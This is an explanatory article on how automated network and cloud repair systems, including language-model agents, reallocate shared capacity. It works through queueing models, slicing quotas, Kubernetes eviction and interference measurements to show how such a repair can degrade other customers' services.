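# Automated remediation by resource reallocation in live network services and its risks to other customers

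## Shared capacity, latency and automated repair

Automated remediation by resource reallocation uses software to repair a slow network service by giving it more of a shared resource, such as processor time, memory, radio spectrum or link bandwidth. Telecoms operators and cloud providers both use it. The software detects that a service has become slow, identifies a likely cause and moves capacity to the service, with or without a person's approval. Because the shared capacity is finite, a repair for one customer can slow or break another customer's service.

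A customer here is anyone whose service runs on the shared infrastructure (engineers often write "tenant"). Operators put many customers on the same equipment because their demand rarely peaks at the same time. Suppose ten customers each need 10 units of capacity a tenth of the time and almost nothing otherwise. If each has its own equipment, the operator must buy 100 units, and most of them are idle at any given moment. If all ten share one pool and their busy periods are independent, 40 units are nearly always enough, because five or more customers are busy at once only about 0.16% of the time. But an event such as a storm or a football final can make all ten busy together, and then the pool is 60 units short.

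Mobile operators can divide a shared network into slices. In *Autonomous networks*, a report for the industry association TM Forum, Webb and Bushaus (2024) describe slicing as creating several logical networks on one physical infrastructure. Each slice can have its own targets. For example, an ambulance service can get short delays and a meter-reading company can get cheap, slow connections, while both use the same masts, cables and processors.

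Such a numerical target is called a service-level objective. A service-level agreement is a contract promising that target to a customer, often with compensation if the operator misses it. TM Forum found that 70% of business customers prioritise compliance with these agreements and that only about a third are satisfied with the service they get, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026).

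Many objectives concern p99 latency, the response time that 99 of 100 requests do not exceed, because the mean can hide slow responses. If delays are independent, a web page that needs 100 requests to load has a 63% chance of getting at least one response slower than the p99, so the slowest 1% of requests affects most visitors to that page. Headroom, the capacity a service holds beyond its present load, protects against slow responses by absorbing bursts of traffic.

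### Why latency climbs near full load

Latency does not rise in proportion to load. It stays low over a wide range and then climbs steeply, and the simplest model of a queue is enough to show why. Jain (2017), in *Analysis of A Single Queue*, sets out the assumptions. Requests arrive at random, one at a time. The time each one takes to process also varies at random, and both the gaps between arrivals and the processing times follow an exponential distribution. One server handles the requests in order of arrival, and the waiting line has no maximum length. If the server can finish C requests a second and receives L, the mean time a request spends in the system, waiting included, is

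T = 1 / (C − L)

In the long run, the mean number of requests in the system is L/(C − L). By Little's law, this number also equals the arrival rate, L, multiplied by the mean stay, so the mean stay is 1/(C − L). It therefore depends only on the headroom, which is the gap between capacity and load. Halving the headroom doubles the mean stay, and this takes much less extra traffic near full load than at light load. In Jain's example, a gateway that can forward 500 packets a second receives 125, and packets spend about 2.7 milliseconds in it on average, compared with 2 milliseconds if there were never a queue.

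The p99 follows from the same model. The share of requests that take longer than some time t is e^(−t/T), and setting that share to 1% gives t = T × ln 100, so

p99 = 4.605 × T

Long stays are therefore normal in this queue and can occur without any fault. *Waiting time distribution in M/M/1*, a set of teaching notes from KTH in Stockholm, points out that stays of two, three and even four times the mean are not uncommon. About one request in twenty takes more than three times the mean.

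For a server with capacity for 100 requests a second, the two formulas give these figures:

| Load (requests a second) | Headroom | Mean time | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 20 ms | 92 ms |
| 70 | 30 | 33 ms | 154 ms |
| 80 | 20 | 50 ms | 230 ms |
| 90 | 10 | 100 ms | 461 ms |
| 95 | 5 | 200 ms | 921 ms |
| 99 | 1 | 1,000 ms | 4,605 ms |

Going from 50 to 70 requests a second adds about 60 ms to the p99. Going from 90 to 95 adds 460 ms.

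No live service is quite this queue. Processing times are rarely exponential, requests come in bursts, and most services run on many servers with limited buffers. The shape survives a good deal of this. Lecture slides from the University of Calgary give the mean number of waiting requests for one server with any distribution of processing times:

(ρ² + L²σ²) / (2(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the utilisation, L/C, and σ² is the variance of the processing times. The formula still divides by 1 − ρ, so the queue still grows without limit as utilisation approaches 1. Jain's formula for several servers working from one queue has the same divisor. More variable processing times increase the mean time at a given utilisation. If every request took exactly 10 ms, a server running at 90 out of 100 would have a mean time of 55 ms instead of 100 ms, but the curve would turn upwards in much the same place. Bursty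 arrivals generally cause longer delays than the simple model predicts. All these formulas give long-run averages, which do not exist once load exceeds capacity, because the queue then grows until requests time out or the buffer overflows.

### Two services, one of them failing

In a simple example, two services, A and B, belong to different customers of the same operator. Each can handle 100 requests a second. A receives 90, so its mean latency is 100 ms and its p99 is 461 ms. B receives 70, which gives a mean of 33 ms and a p99 of 154 ms. Both have a p99 objective of 250 ms, which A misses by 211 ms and B meets with 96 ms to spare.

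Rearranging the formula gives the headroom needed to meet the objective, which is 4.605 divided by 0.25 seconds, or about 18.4 requests a second. A has 10, so it needs 8.4 more. B has 30 and is an obvious place to find it, but any headroom A gains from B reduces B's by the same amount.

### The repair loop

Whoever repairs A, a night-shift engineer or a piece of software, has to measure, diagnose, choose, act and verify.

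At 90 requests a second, one minute of traffic contains 5,400 requests, only 54 of which are slower than the p99 latency. A shorter measurement window makes the p99 fluctuate more, and a longer one delays the alarm.

Diagnosis matters because different faults can produce the same latency. A's mean would be 100 ms if its traffic had grown from 80 to 90 requests a second, or if traffic had stayed at 80 and a failed machine had cut capacity from 100 to 90. The cause may also be unrelated to the amount of capacity. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a service breaches its latency objective just after a routine software update. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns the service, then runs a few queries on logs and measurements to distinguish between possible explanations. It might then propose switching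 off the new feature or shifting traffic elsewhere. A controller that added capacity whenever a service was slow would leave the faulty update in place and use up resources that others might need.

The remediation system chooses one of several remedies that could work, such as adding capacity for A, sending it less traffic, or returning to the previous software version. It acts by sending the change to whatever system controls the resource, then verifies the result by measuring again for long enough to tell a recovery from a lull. In the case that Bilal and colleagues describe, the change first passes policy checks and reaches only a small part of the service, with conditions set in advance for undoing it. If the final measurement covers only A, the system will record a success when A recovers, regardless of what has happened to B.

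Telecoms standards describe much the same cycle in broader steps. In *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks*, Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues (2026) divide the closed loop defined by the European standards body ETSI into detecting or predicting a fault, analysing its root cause, and resolving it. They attribute the recent interest in language models to the resolution step, because choosing a corrective action takes planning and reasoning.

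### Three kinds of controller

A controller is any automated system that measures a service and changes its resources. The simplest is the fixed-rule autoscaler, which follows a rule an engineer wrote in advance, such as adding a server if average processor use stays above 70% for five minutes. The engineer diagnosed the problem and chose the response when writing the rule, so at run time the software only checks a condition. Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do. The rule fails when the engineer's assumption about the cause is wrong. For example, if the service is slow because its database has locked up, extra servers only send the database more work.

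A learned controller replaces the written rule with a statistical model. Engineers fit the model to past measurements, or train it by trial and error in a simulator, until it turns readings into good settings. It can add capacity before the morning peak instead of reacting to it. Nobody can read its policy the way they could read a written rule, but its outputs are usually a few numbers within a known range, and engineers can compare them with years of records.

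In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the queries and actions over several steps. Bilal and colleagues call a system "agentic" if it keeps track of its state between steps, selects its own tools and carries out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some steps. An ordinary program, which NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* calls the harness, takes in the goal, manages the memory and connects the model to the operator's tools. Unlike the older controllers, the agent can use trouble tickets, manuals and handover notes, which contain much of the useful context, and it can attempt a repair for which nobody wrote a rule.

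That breadth also creates new ways to fail. Bilal and colleagues list several, including wrong diagnoses, outdated evidence, unsafe use of tools, and manipulation through the text that the model reads. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Gabriele Di Piazza of the automation vendor Blue Planet said that operators could validate earlier machine-learning systems over time, but must build trust from scratch again with systems that generate their own configurations.

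A controller's sophistication does not determine how much it may do without human approval. A simple autoscaler acts on its own, while many language-model agents can only read data and make suggestions.

### How much operators have handed over

The telecoms industry measures authority on a scale from 0 to 5. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) defines the levels by who handles five tasks: awareness of the network's state, analysis, decision, execution, and intent (setting goals).

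| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0, manual | People do everything, with some help from monitoring software |
| 1, assisted | Software executes specific, repetitive subtasks that people have configured |
| 2, partial | Software executes by fixed rules and helps with awareness and analysis; people decide |
| 3, conditional | Software handles awareness and execution; people share analysis and decisions with it |
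| 4, high | Software also analyses and decides, in selected scenarios; people share the setting of goals |
| 5, full | Software does all five tasks in all scenarios |

An autoscaler that adds servers by a fixed rule fits Level 2, because people made the decision when they wrote the rule. An agent that decides on its own to give A some of B's capacity, and then does so, operates at Level 4.

*Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) reports that assessors score one job in one part of a network, never the whole network, so announcements of "Level 4 networks" can mislead. Australia's NBN Co earned the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026 for a single service on its fixed wireless network, where certain weather bends radio signals and degrades connections. Its agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback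 and without human intervention in the standard workflow. At its Innovate Asia 2026 event, covered by TelecomTV, TM Forum counted 53 Level 4 certifications held by 20 operators, up from 15 held by six, and 87% of the certifications came from Asia.

Across an operator's whole business, the level of autonomy is much lower. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026), TM Forum's March 2026 report places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. An Accenture study cited in the same article put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and TM Forum itself considers its evaluation tool too subjective. Executives at Blue Planet, which sells automation, also told Fierce Network that operators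 claim more autonomy in public than they admit to in private. A cautious reading is that most operators are somewhere between Levels 1 and 3, with Level 4 in isolated areas.

Reallocating capacity means changing a live network, and automation of such changes lags. Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* draws on self-assessments by 45 operators between 2024 and 2026. The management of network changes averaged only 1.9 on the scale, compared with 2.7 for fault management and 3.9 for energy saving. This category also includes upgrades and new service setup, so the score for reallocation alone may differ. The low average is consistent with what Pearce (2026) reported in November in *Autonomous networks are one thing*: operators are deploying agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, but letting them make and carry out operational decisions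 without people is still a longer-term ambition.

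## What an agent can move, and who gives it up

Reallocation means any change to a service's share of capacity, its priority or its placement. Priority determines which service goes first when there is too little capacity for all of them. Placement is where a service's programs run and which machines, links or masts carry its traffic. The slow service that the repair is meant to help is the receiving service, and any service that gives up capacity or spare room for the repair is a donor. In the example of the two services, A is the receiving service and B is the obvious donor.

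An action counts as reallocation if it would change the resources available to any service even with every service's software and traffic held constant. Other repairs can look similar. A restart clears a program's accumulated errors and gives it back the same resources. Reverting to an earlier software version changes how the program uses its resources. Replacing a broken machine restores the total without changing each service's share.

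Microsoft describes a typical restart in its documentation for Azure SRE Agent, a language-model agent that repairs services on the company's cloud. An application's memory use has climbed to 94%, nobody has changed its software recently, and a restart fixed a similar incident before. The agent restarts the application, and memory use falls to 42%. The restart doesn't change what other services can use. In another case, the agent might respond to the same symptom by adding capacity, which would be a reallocation.

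Reverting a program to an old version can take up extra room while the repair is under way. Kubernetes, the open-source software that runs a large part of the world's cloud services, starts copies of the old version before it has stopped all copies of the new one. By default it may run up to a quarter more copies than usual, so for a few minutes the repair uses room that others might want. A hardware fault can also call for a reallocation. techAU (2026) reports a proof of concept at the Australian operator Telstra in which software moved network applications to healthy hardware within minutes of a fault, where they took up room that other applications could have used.

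### The main actions

An agent can relieve a slow service in at least seven ways. The speeds below are typical and vary a good deal between systems.

| Action | Donor | Speed | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing on idle capacity | Whoever would have needed it later, if anyone | Seconds on a running machine, minutes for a new one | Yes, if the receiving service can manage without it |
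| Taking part of another service's share | That service | Under a second for processor time, longer for memory | Yes, but a program that ran out of memory has to restart |
| Changing weights or priority | Services with lower weight or priority, when the resource is busy | Milliseconds to seconds | Yes, but late responses stay late |
| Moving workloads to other machines | Services on the destination machines | Seconds to minutes, longer with much data | Usually, at the cost of a second interruption |
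| Rerouting traffic | Services on the new route or servers | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but open connections may break |
| Shifting radio load between cells | Users of the neighbouring cells | Seconds to minutes | Yes, as phones gradually move back |
| Limiting or refusing requests | Whoever sent those requests | Almost at once | The limit yes, the refused requests no |

The simplest case to calculate is taking part of a share. A needs 8.4 more requests a second of headroom, so the agent cuts B's capacity from 100 to 91.6 and raises A's to 108.4. A then has the 18.4 of headroom its objective requires, and B keeps 21.6 of its original 30. B has the same objective as A, so the agent could take at most 11.6 from B without making B miss it too.

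Rerouting can produce the same result without changing either service's capacity. If B's servers can run A's program, the agent can send them 8.4 of A's requests each second. A's servers then receive 81.6 requests a second and B's receive 78.4, which again leaves 18.4 and 21.6 of headroom. An operator who compared only capacities before and after would conclude that B had given up nothing, so the definition of reallocation has to include placement. The same thing happens on network links, where traffic rerouted around one congested link fills another.

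Weights matter only when services compete for a resource. Suppose A and B have equal weights and share one processor that can handle 200 requests a second. Each is guaranteed 100 and can use whatever the other leaves idle. If the agent changes the weights to two to one in A's favour, B is guaranteed only 67, slightly less than its load of 70. B will usually get more than that, because A's load averages only 90. But during a long burst of requests to A, B's queue grows until the burst ends.

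Sharing can benefit the donor. If A and B shared one queue for that processor instead of having separate allotments, they would have 40 units of headroom between them and both would have a p99 of 115 ms, which is faster than B is now. But B would lose its protection from A. If A's traffic rose from 90 to 130 requests a second, the queue would grow without limit and both customers would fail, whereas with separate capacity only A would fail.

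To move a workload, the agent starts a copy of the program on another machine, directs new requests to it and stops the old copy. This is quick for a program that stores nothing but slow for a database, because its data has to be moved too. If A and B share a machine, the agent can also move B, the donor, to give A more room, but this interrupts service for B's customer.

In a mobile network, a phone normally switches to a neighbouring cell when that cell's signal is stronger than its current cell's by some margin. An agent can reduce this margin so that phones near the edge of a crowded cell switch earlier. These phones often end up with a weaker signal than before and need more spectrum to carry the same data, so the neighbour's load can rise by more than the crowded cell's load falls.

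Refusing requests takes no capacity from other services. A could meet its objective by turning away 8.4 of its 90 requests a second, about 9% of its traffic. A's own users would then be the donors, and a p99 calculated only from answered requests would still look healthy. If the agent instead limited B's queries to a database that both services use, B would be the donor.

### How mobile networks divide spectrum among slices

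Radio networks have an unusually exact vocabulary for shares, which comes from 3GPP, the international partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks. Its policy for dividing radio resources gives each slice, or each group of slices, three percentages. 3GPP's *Add note for RRMPolicy* (2021), a proposed amendment that reproduces the policy, defines them as follows. The maximum is the most that the slice may use, the minimum is what the network guarantees it, and the dedicated share is the part of that guarantee that no other slice may ever use. Subtracting one percentage from another gives three parts with different rules for borrowing:

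| Part of the slice's quota | Size | Guaranteed to the slice | Other slices may use it while it is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Dedicated share | Yes | No |
| Prioritised | Minimum minus dedicated share | Yes, whenever the slice needs it | Yes |
| Shared | Maximum minus minimum | No | Yes |

The minimum shares of all the slices in a cell can add up to at most 100%, and so can the dedicated shares. The maximums can add up to more because no slice is guaranteed its maximum. In a machine-readable version of the policy, 3GPP (2020) set the default maximum to 100% and the other two defaults to zero. With these defaults, a slice may use the whole cell but is guaranteed none of it.

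Suppose one cell serves an ambulance service, ordinary broadband users and a meter-reading company:

| Slice | Dedicated | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Broadband | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Meters | 0% | 5% | 20% |

On a quiet evening, the ambulance slice and the meters use 5% of the cell each. Broadband can then take up to 85%, including the 20% that the ambulance slice has priority on but does not need. The unused half of the ambulance slice's dedicated share stays empty even when broadband is busy. After a motorway accident, the ambulance slice needs 60% but is guaranteed only 30%. If the other two slices also use their full minimums, all three compete for the remaining 25%, so the ambulance slice gets between 30% and 55%.

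Suppose an agent had raised broadband's minimum from 40% to 60% earlier that evening to speed it up. The minimums would add up to 95%, which the rules allow, but only 5% of the cell would be left to compete over. In the same emergency, the ambulance slice could then get at most 35%, which would make it a donor even though its own three percentages hadn't changed.

A slice can receive its full minimum percentage of spectrum and still be slow, because the same blocks of spectrum carry less data to a phone with a poor signal. Besides spectrum, 3GPP lists the number of connected users and the number of data connections as resources that the policy can divide. A base station can take back borrowed spectrum within milliseconds, because it reassigns blocks that often, but a borrowed place in a quota of connected users comes back only when a user disconnects or the station drops one.

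The policy leaves much of this to the manufacturers. Nokia proposed the 2021 amendment because the text was unclear about how base stations should apply the percentages when setting up calls, and warned that different equipment might apply them differently. The note it drafted states only that stations may reserve or allocate the resources for users entitled to them. An agent that changes the same percentage on two makes of base station may therefore get different results.

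### Requests, limits and eviction in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has a similar scheme for computing. It runs programs in pods, each of which usually holds one copy of one program. A pod's request is the processor time and memory that Kubernetes counts when it looks for a machine with enough room. The requests on a machine cannot add up to more than the machine can offer. A pod's limit is the most it may use, and the limits on a machine may add up to more than its capacity. Requests correspond roughly to the minimum in the radio policy, and limits to the maximum. An optional setting can give a program entire processor cores that no other pod may use, much like a dedicated share.

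A service sharing a machine can be squeezed much as the ambulance slice was. Suppose A requests 8 cores and B requests 6 on a 16-core machine, and neither has a limit. When both want as much processor time as they can get, the machine divides it roughly in proportion to their requests, so B gets about 6.9 cores. If an agent raises A's request to 10, the increase takes only the two cores that nobody had requested, and B's request stays at 6. But B now gets only 6 cores when both services are busy.

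Memory is harder to take back than processor time. A program that reaches its processor limit slows down, but the operating system kills a program that exceeds its memory limit. If the whole machine runs short of memory, Kubernetes evicts (stops) pods, and replacements have to start elsewhere. It begins with pods that use more memory than they requested, lowest priority first. A service may use more memory than it requested for months without trouble, then lose a pod because a neighbouring service has started to use its own requested memory.

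Kubernetes also uses priority when it places pods. If a high-priority pod fits on no machine, Kubernetes can evict lower-priority pods to make room. The evicted pods have 30 seconds to shut down by default. If their replacements don't fit anywhere, the donor service runs with fewer copies, or none, until there is room. The owner of a service can set a minimum number of copies that must stay up, but Kubernetes can go below it if it can't otherwise make room for a higher-priority pod.

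An agent can therefore cause an eviction without choosing the donor. It requests three more copies of A at high priority, and Kubernetes selects which pods to evict. The agent's action log would show only that it added three copies of A, so an engineer would have to check the Kubernetes event log to find out whose capacity was taken.

### When idle capacity is someone's reserve

Drawing on idle capacity can hurt a customer later, even though it seems to be the one action that takes nothing from anyone. Suppose B runs on four machines, each handling up to 25 requests a second, and the operator keeps a fifth idle in case one of them fails. An agent gives the fifth machine to A. A's capacity rises to 125 requests a second and its p99 falls to 132 ms, while B's latency doesn't change. Then one of B's machines fails. The spare would soon have restored B to full capacity, but A is now using it,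 so B has a capacity of 75 for a load of 70, and its p99 is 921 ms.

B became a donor as soon as the agent took the machine, before the failure came. It gave up protection against a failure, which counts as spare room even if nothing ever fails. The operator had set this machine aside for a particular service. Taking an idle machine that nobody has reserved and nobody is likely to need involves no donor in any useful sense. If it did, every repair would have a donor, because somebody might want almost any idle machine one day, and the word would no longer distinguish anything.

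How quickly the agent can return the machine also matters. B loses very little if the agent returns it within the few seconds B would need anyway to detect the failure and switch over. Similarly, under the radio policy, a reserve can be prioritised, so that others may borrow it, if its owner can reclaim it at once, but it has to be dedicated if it must be free at every moment. The agent cannot tell from a utilisation reading which kind it has found, because a reserve machine and a forgotten one both show zero.

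A common pool is a harder case because no part of it belongs to any one customer. Suppose ten customers share 40 units, as in the earlier example, and an agent permanently assigns 10 units to one of them. The other nine now share 30 and run short whenever four or more are busy at once, which is about 0.83% of the time instead of 0.16%. Shortages are now about five times as frequent for these nine customers, but the loss would not appear on a bill or a settings page. It seems right to call all nine donors, though each has given up only a small amount.

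### What cloud repair agents may change

According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow. It can resize a virtual machine, change the settings of a container service, create resources and assign access roles. It starts with read-only access, and the customer has to grant it permission to make changes. It never runs commands that delete resources, cannot use the store for passwords and encryption keys, and does not change resources that an administrator has locked as read-only. Microsoft's guide to the agent's run modes says that customers decide whether it needs approval for each change.

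An agent's permission can cover a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, the account under which a company rents its cloud services. Microsoft recommends subscription-wide permission only for development and testing. An agent with that permission cannot shrink the machines of an unrelated Azure customer. But a software company may serve thousands of its own customers from one subscription, and the agent can then affect all of them. Azure also caps the number of processor cores that a subscription can use in each region, so an agent that adds cores for one customer may leave another unable to grow later that day.

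In November 2026 Microsoft extended the agent to AWS and Google Cloud. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* describes a public preview that lets the agent investigate services on both. Connections to Google Cloud start with read access. A customer can switch them to write access, but the agent still has only the permissions the customer has granted it there.

AWS moved more slowly, at first advising customers to give its DevOps Agent read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new* (2026), the agent gained "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks it to perform. Those that create or modify resources are off by default. The permissions that go with them look very broad, as AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows changes to nearly every AWS service apart from those that manage identities and accounts.

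In practice the agent can do much less than that. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested it on two simulated network faults shortly after the release. When a person approves a change, the agent receives temporary permission for that one operation, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. The agent could not restore a missing firewall rule because that operation was not on the list, even though the broad policy allowed it. It did restore a missing network route after approval.

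Neither of these repairs gave a service more capacity, so the test shows little about reallocation. However, one of the fixed prohibitions Takayama describes rules out a common way of adding capacity. The agent refuses to start a virtual machine that comes with its own access role, because the role might give the agent powers it should not have. The agent also refuses to delete resources, even with approval. AWS's *Document history* (2026), which now uses the name AWS Ops Agent, shows that on 2 December the company added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it, and rolling back its changes.

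### RAN Guardian and MINDR

The best-documented telecoms agent that reallocates capacity on a live network is RAN Guardian, which Deutsche Telekom built with Google's Gemini models. RAN stands for radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to masts. The system uses several agents in sequence. One searches public directories and social media for upcoming events in Germany and estimates their location and attendance. Another checks whether nearby antennas have enough capacity, monitors the load during the event and recommends changes. A third carries out the changes, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and records the outcome.

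Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that RAN Guardian, launched in November 2025, started more than 100 remediation actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During Carnival in February 2026, it identified about 130 events and parades, each with more than 10,000 expected visitors. The system checked all 611 mobile sites that served them and monitored most of the sites live. Only five sites, fewer than 1%, reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the events. The company is now introducing it in the Czech Republic and Croatia.

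Readers cannot tell from these counts of actions and sites how many of the 100 actions were reallocations, which settings changed, or how many actions helped. Neither announcement includes a figure for neighbouring cells or for users outside the events. If the agent shifted phones from a crowded site to the next one, residents near the next site gave up capacity, and nobody outside the company can tell whether their connections slowed. Deutsche Telekom could probably find out, since it already measures load at its sites.

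Research simulations can have the same gap. In *Reimagining RAN Automation in 6G*, Habib, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that divide blocks of spectrum among slices and can also steer traffic. In their model, the slices' allocations always add up to the cell's total, so any block one slice gains comes from another. They modelled seven cells but measured performance in only one, using the other six as sources of interference. The reported delay reductions of up to 60.9% therefore don't cover users in the neighbouring cells.

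Deutsche Telekom announced MINDR in early 2026 as the successor to RAN Guardian. MINDR also covers the transport network, whose links carry traffic between sites, and the core, which handles tasks such as connecting users and routing their data. Several agents combine measurements from all these parts to follow a service from end to end, find the cause of a fault and support its repair. At the time of the announcement, the company had tested the system and planned the first production releases for later in 2026. It has not listed the actions that MINDR may take. Plausible ones include rerouting traffic and moving core functions between machines, which would change who the donors are. A radio adjustment mostly affects people near the mast, but a transport link or a core server can carry the traffic of customers in several cities.

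## Harm to other customers: what counts as a side effect

A side effect is any change that a repair causes in a service other than the one receiving capacity. If B slows down because an agent took capacity from it, that is a side effect even if the agent did so deliberately. Some side effects are welcome, as when A and B pool their capacity and B becomes faster. Harmful ones make a customer's service slower, less reliable or less able to handle the next burst of traffic, and they can affect customers who gave up no capacity.

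### Moving 10 units, and moving 20

In the worked example, service A has 10 units of headroom and service B has 30, where one unit is the capacity to handle one request a second. Both have a p99 objective of 250 ms. If the agent moves 20 units from B to A, A's p99 falls from 461 ms to 154 ms and B's rises from 154 ms to 461 ms, so one customer still misses the objective. Moving 10 units instead gives each service 20 units of headroom and a p99 of 230 ms, and both meet the objective.

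| Units moved | A's p99 | B's p99 | Extra load B can take and still meet its objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 ms | 154 ms | 11.6 requests a second |
| 8.4 | 250 ms | 213 ms | 3.2 |
| 10 | 230 ms | 230 ms | 1.6 |
| 20 | 154 ms | 461 ms | None |

The 10-unit move immediately adds 76 ms to B's p99, which any latency graph will show within minutes. It also reduces B's headroom, which no dashboard shows that day. If B's load rises from 70 to 78 requests a second a week later, its p99 will reach 384 ms, compared with 209 ms without the move. An engineer who investigates the breach will find that traffic rose just before it and may well not look for another cause.

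Anyone who knows how B's load varies can estimate how much the lost headroom raises B's risk of missing its objective. Suppose the load in B's busiest hour follows a normal distribution from day to day, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4. Before the move, B misses its objective when the load passes 81.6, which happens on roughly one day in 500. After the move, the threshold falls to 71.6, which the load passes on about one day in three. The added risk also depends on how long the move lasts, and it is very small if the agent returns the units within the hour.

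Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, ran a controller of this kind on a small 5G network with three slices and five phones. About every four seconds, their software estimated how much of its normal share each slice was using. It cut the share of any slice using less than half by a quarter, and added five percentage points to the share of any slice using all of it or more, if enough was available. In one cycle, the first slice's demand was 116% of its share, so the controller raised that share from 34% to 39% of the cell. The second slice was using a third of its share, so the controller cut that share from 33% to 24.8%.

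The second slice still had more than twice the capacity it was using, so the cut probably did no immediate harm. But its spare capacity fell from about 22 points to 14. Only five of the eight points it lost went to the first slice, and the other three stayed in reserve. The rule would return the full share within about ten seconds if traffic picked up, which limits the risk. Sinha and colleagues did not measure speed or delay for individual phones, so it is unknown whether any of these cuts slowed or delayed a burst of traffic.

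### Services that keep their quota and still slow down

A quota guarantees a service a set number of processor cores or a set percentage of spectrum, but how much work the service can do also depends on resources the quota doesn't cover.

One of these is the processor cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. Several cores usually share part of it. When a neighbour reads through a large amount of data, it pushes B's data out, and B has to fetch it again from the much slower main memory. Suppose this lengthens B's average processing time from 10 ms to 11 ms. B's capacity drops from 100 requests a second to 91 and its p99 rises from 154 to 220 ms, even though it has the same cores. If B had already given 10 units to A, the same slowdown would raise its p99 to 390 ms.

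Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel between main memory and the processor, is harder to divide than cores. *Affinity Tailor* (2026) reports that bandwidth per core has stayed comparatively flat over recent generations of Google's servers. It also reports that when the operating system moves part of a program to another core, the program arrives without its cached data and displaces the data of the program that used that core before. The moved program then reads so much from main memory that every service on the machine gets less bandwidth. An agent that moves a workload between machines will probably cause a similar burst of reads at the destination.

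Electrical power is a less obvious channel for harm. *Heracles* (Lo, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) explains that modern processors run faster than their rated speed when there is power to spare. A neighbour that draws a lot of power can therefore slow the cores of a service that shares nothing else with it.

Disks and network links have queues, so a customer can stay within a storage quota measured in gigabytes and still send enough small writes to delay everyone else's. The link between a server's main processor and its graphics processors (GPUs) can become congested in the same way. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) reports that contention on this link delayed a language-model service's slowest responses enough that the service missed its response-time target. It adds that NVIDIA's hardware partitions, which give each customer a fixed part of a GPU, leave the link shared. The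 test used a small cluster and artificial interference.

In a radio network, two cells that transmit on the same frequency interfere with each other. If an agent sends more traffic through one, a slice in the other can keep its full percentage of spectrum and still carry less traffic. Engineers therefore distinguish resource isolation from performance isolation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based RAN Slicing with Efficient Inter-Slice Isolation* (2025), which deals with military networks, sorts earlier research by this distinction and proposes a slicing method meant to provide both kinds of isolation. Performance is the better test for a side effect because customers experience delay and cannot see quotas.

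### How large the interference is

The classic measurements come from Google's *CPI2* (Zhang, Tune and colleagues, 2013), which tracked how many processor cycles each program needed per instruction, a number that rises when a program keeps waiting for memory. Many of Google's programs run as hundreds of near-identical copies, so the system could learn what was normal and flag a copy that needed far more cycles than the others. It then looked for a culprit, another program on the same machine whose activity rose and fell with the slowdown. Across Google's production machines, it identified a culprit 0.37 times per machine per day, or a few thousand times a day in a large cluster.

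To check these identifications, the engineers throttled about 400 suspects for five minutes each. For high-priority victims, the system had identified the right neighbour about 70% of the time. Interference was about as common on lightly loaded machines as on busy ones, so an agent that chooses a machine for A based on low processor use could still put A next to a harmful neighbour, or make A the harmful neighbour.

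Throttling is also a reallocation, and it had side effects too. One batch task survived its first throttling but stopped abruptly during the second. Another normally ran about 8 threads (parallel strands of work), went up to 80 while throttled, and then ran only 2 for tens of minutes after the engineers lifted the limit. Google owned both the victims and the culprits and could decide that batch work matters less, but a cloud provider that throttles a noisy neighbour is usually slowing another paying customer.

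Lo and colleagues measured each channel separately by running three Google services, at loads from 5% to 95%, beside artificial programs that each stressed a single resource. They compared each service's tail latency with its target. When a neighbour saturated memory bandwidth, web search's latency was more than three times its target at every load up to 75%. A saturated network link left web search within its target at all loads, but pushed an in-memory data store above three times its target from 35% load upwards. Their controller, Heracles, managed cores, cache, power and network traffic together, and kept the services within their targets while raising average machine use to 90%. An operator can therefore prevent much of this harm by managing every channel that matters.

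More recent experiments show the same problem on GPUs, which telecoms companies want to share between radio processing and AI services. In *Beaver*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave each workload its own compute units on one GPU, so that they shared only the memory system. The radio software has 1.5 ms to process each batch of signals from phones. It missed that deadline 93% of the time when a large language model was answering requests on the same GPU, and 84% of the time with a smaller model. In a similar test, a workload that did only arithmetic caused no missed deadlines, which points to memory as the cause. The radio software needs less than a tenth of the available memory bandwidth when it runs alone.

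These radio settings were deliberately demanding. When Yao and colleagues replayed traffic recorded from real mobile networks, 37% to 51% of deadlines were still missed even with separate compute units. A missed deadline can make a phone transmit again, which uses more spectrum and may reduce capacity for other phones in the cell. To protect radio users, their remedy pauses the AI service's memory reads at critical moments. This cut missed deadlines to below 0.1%, but the AI customer's larger model lost 26% of its throughput.

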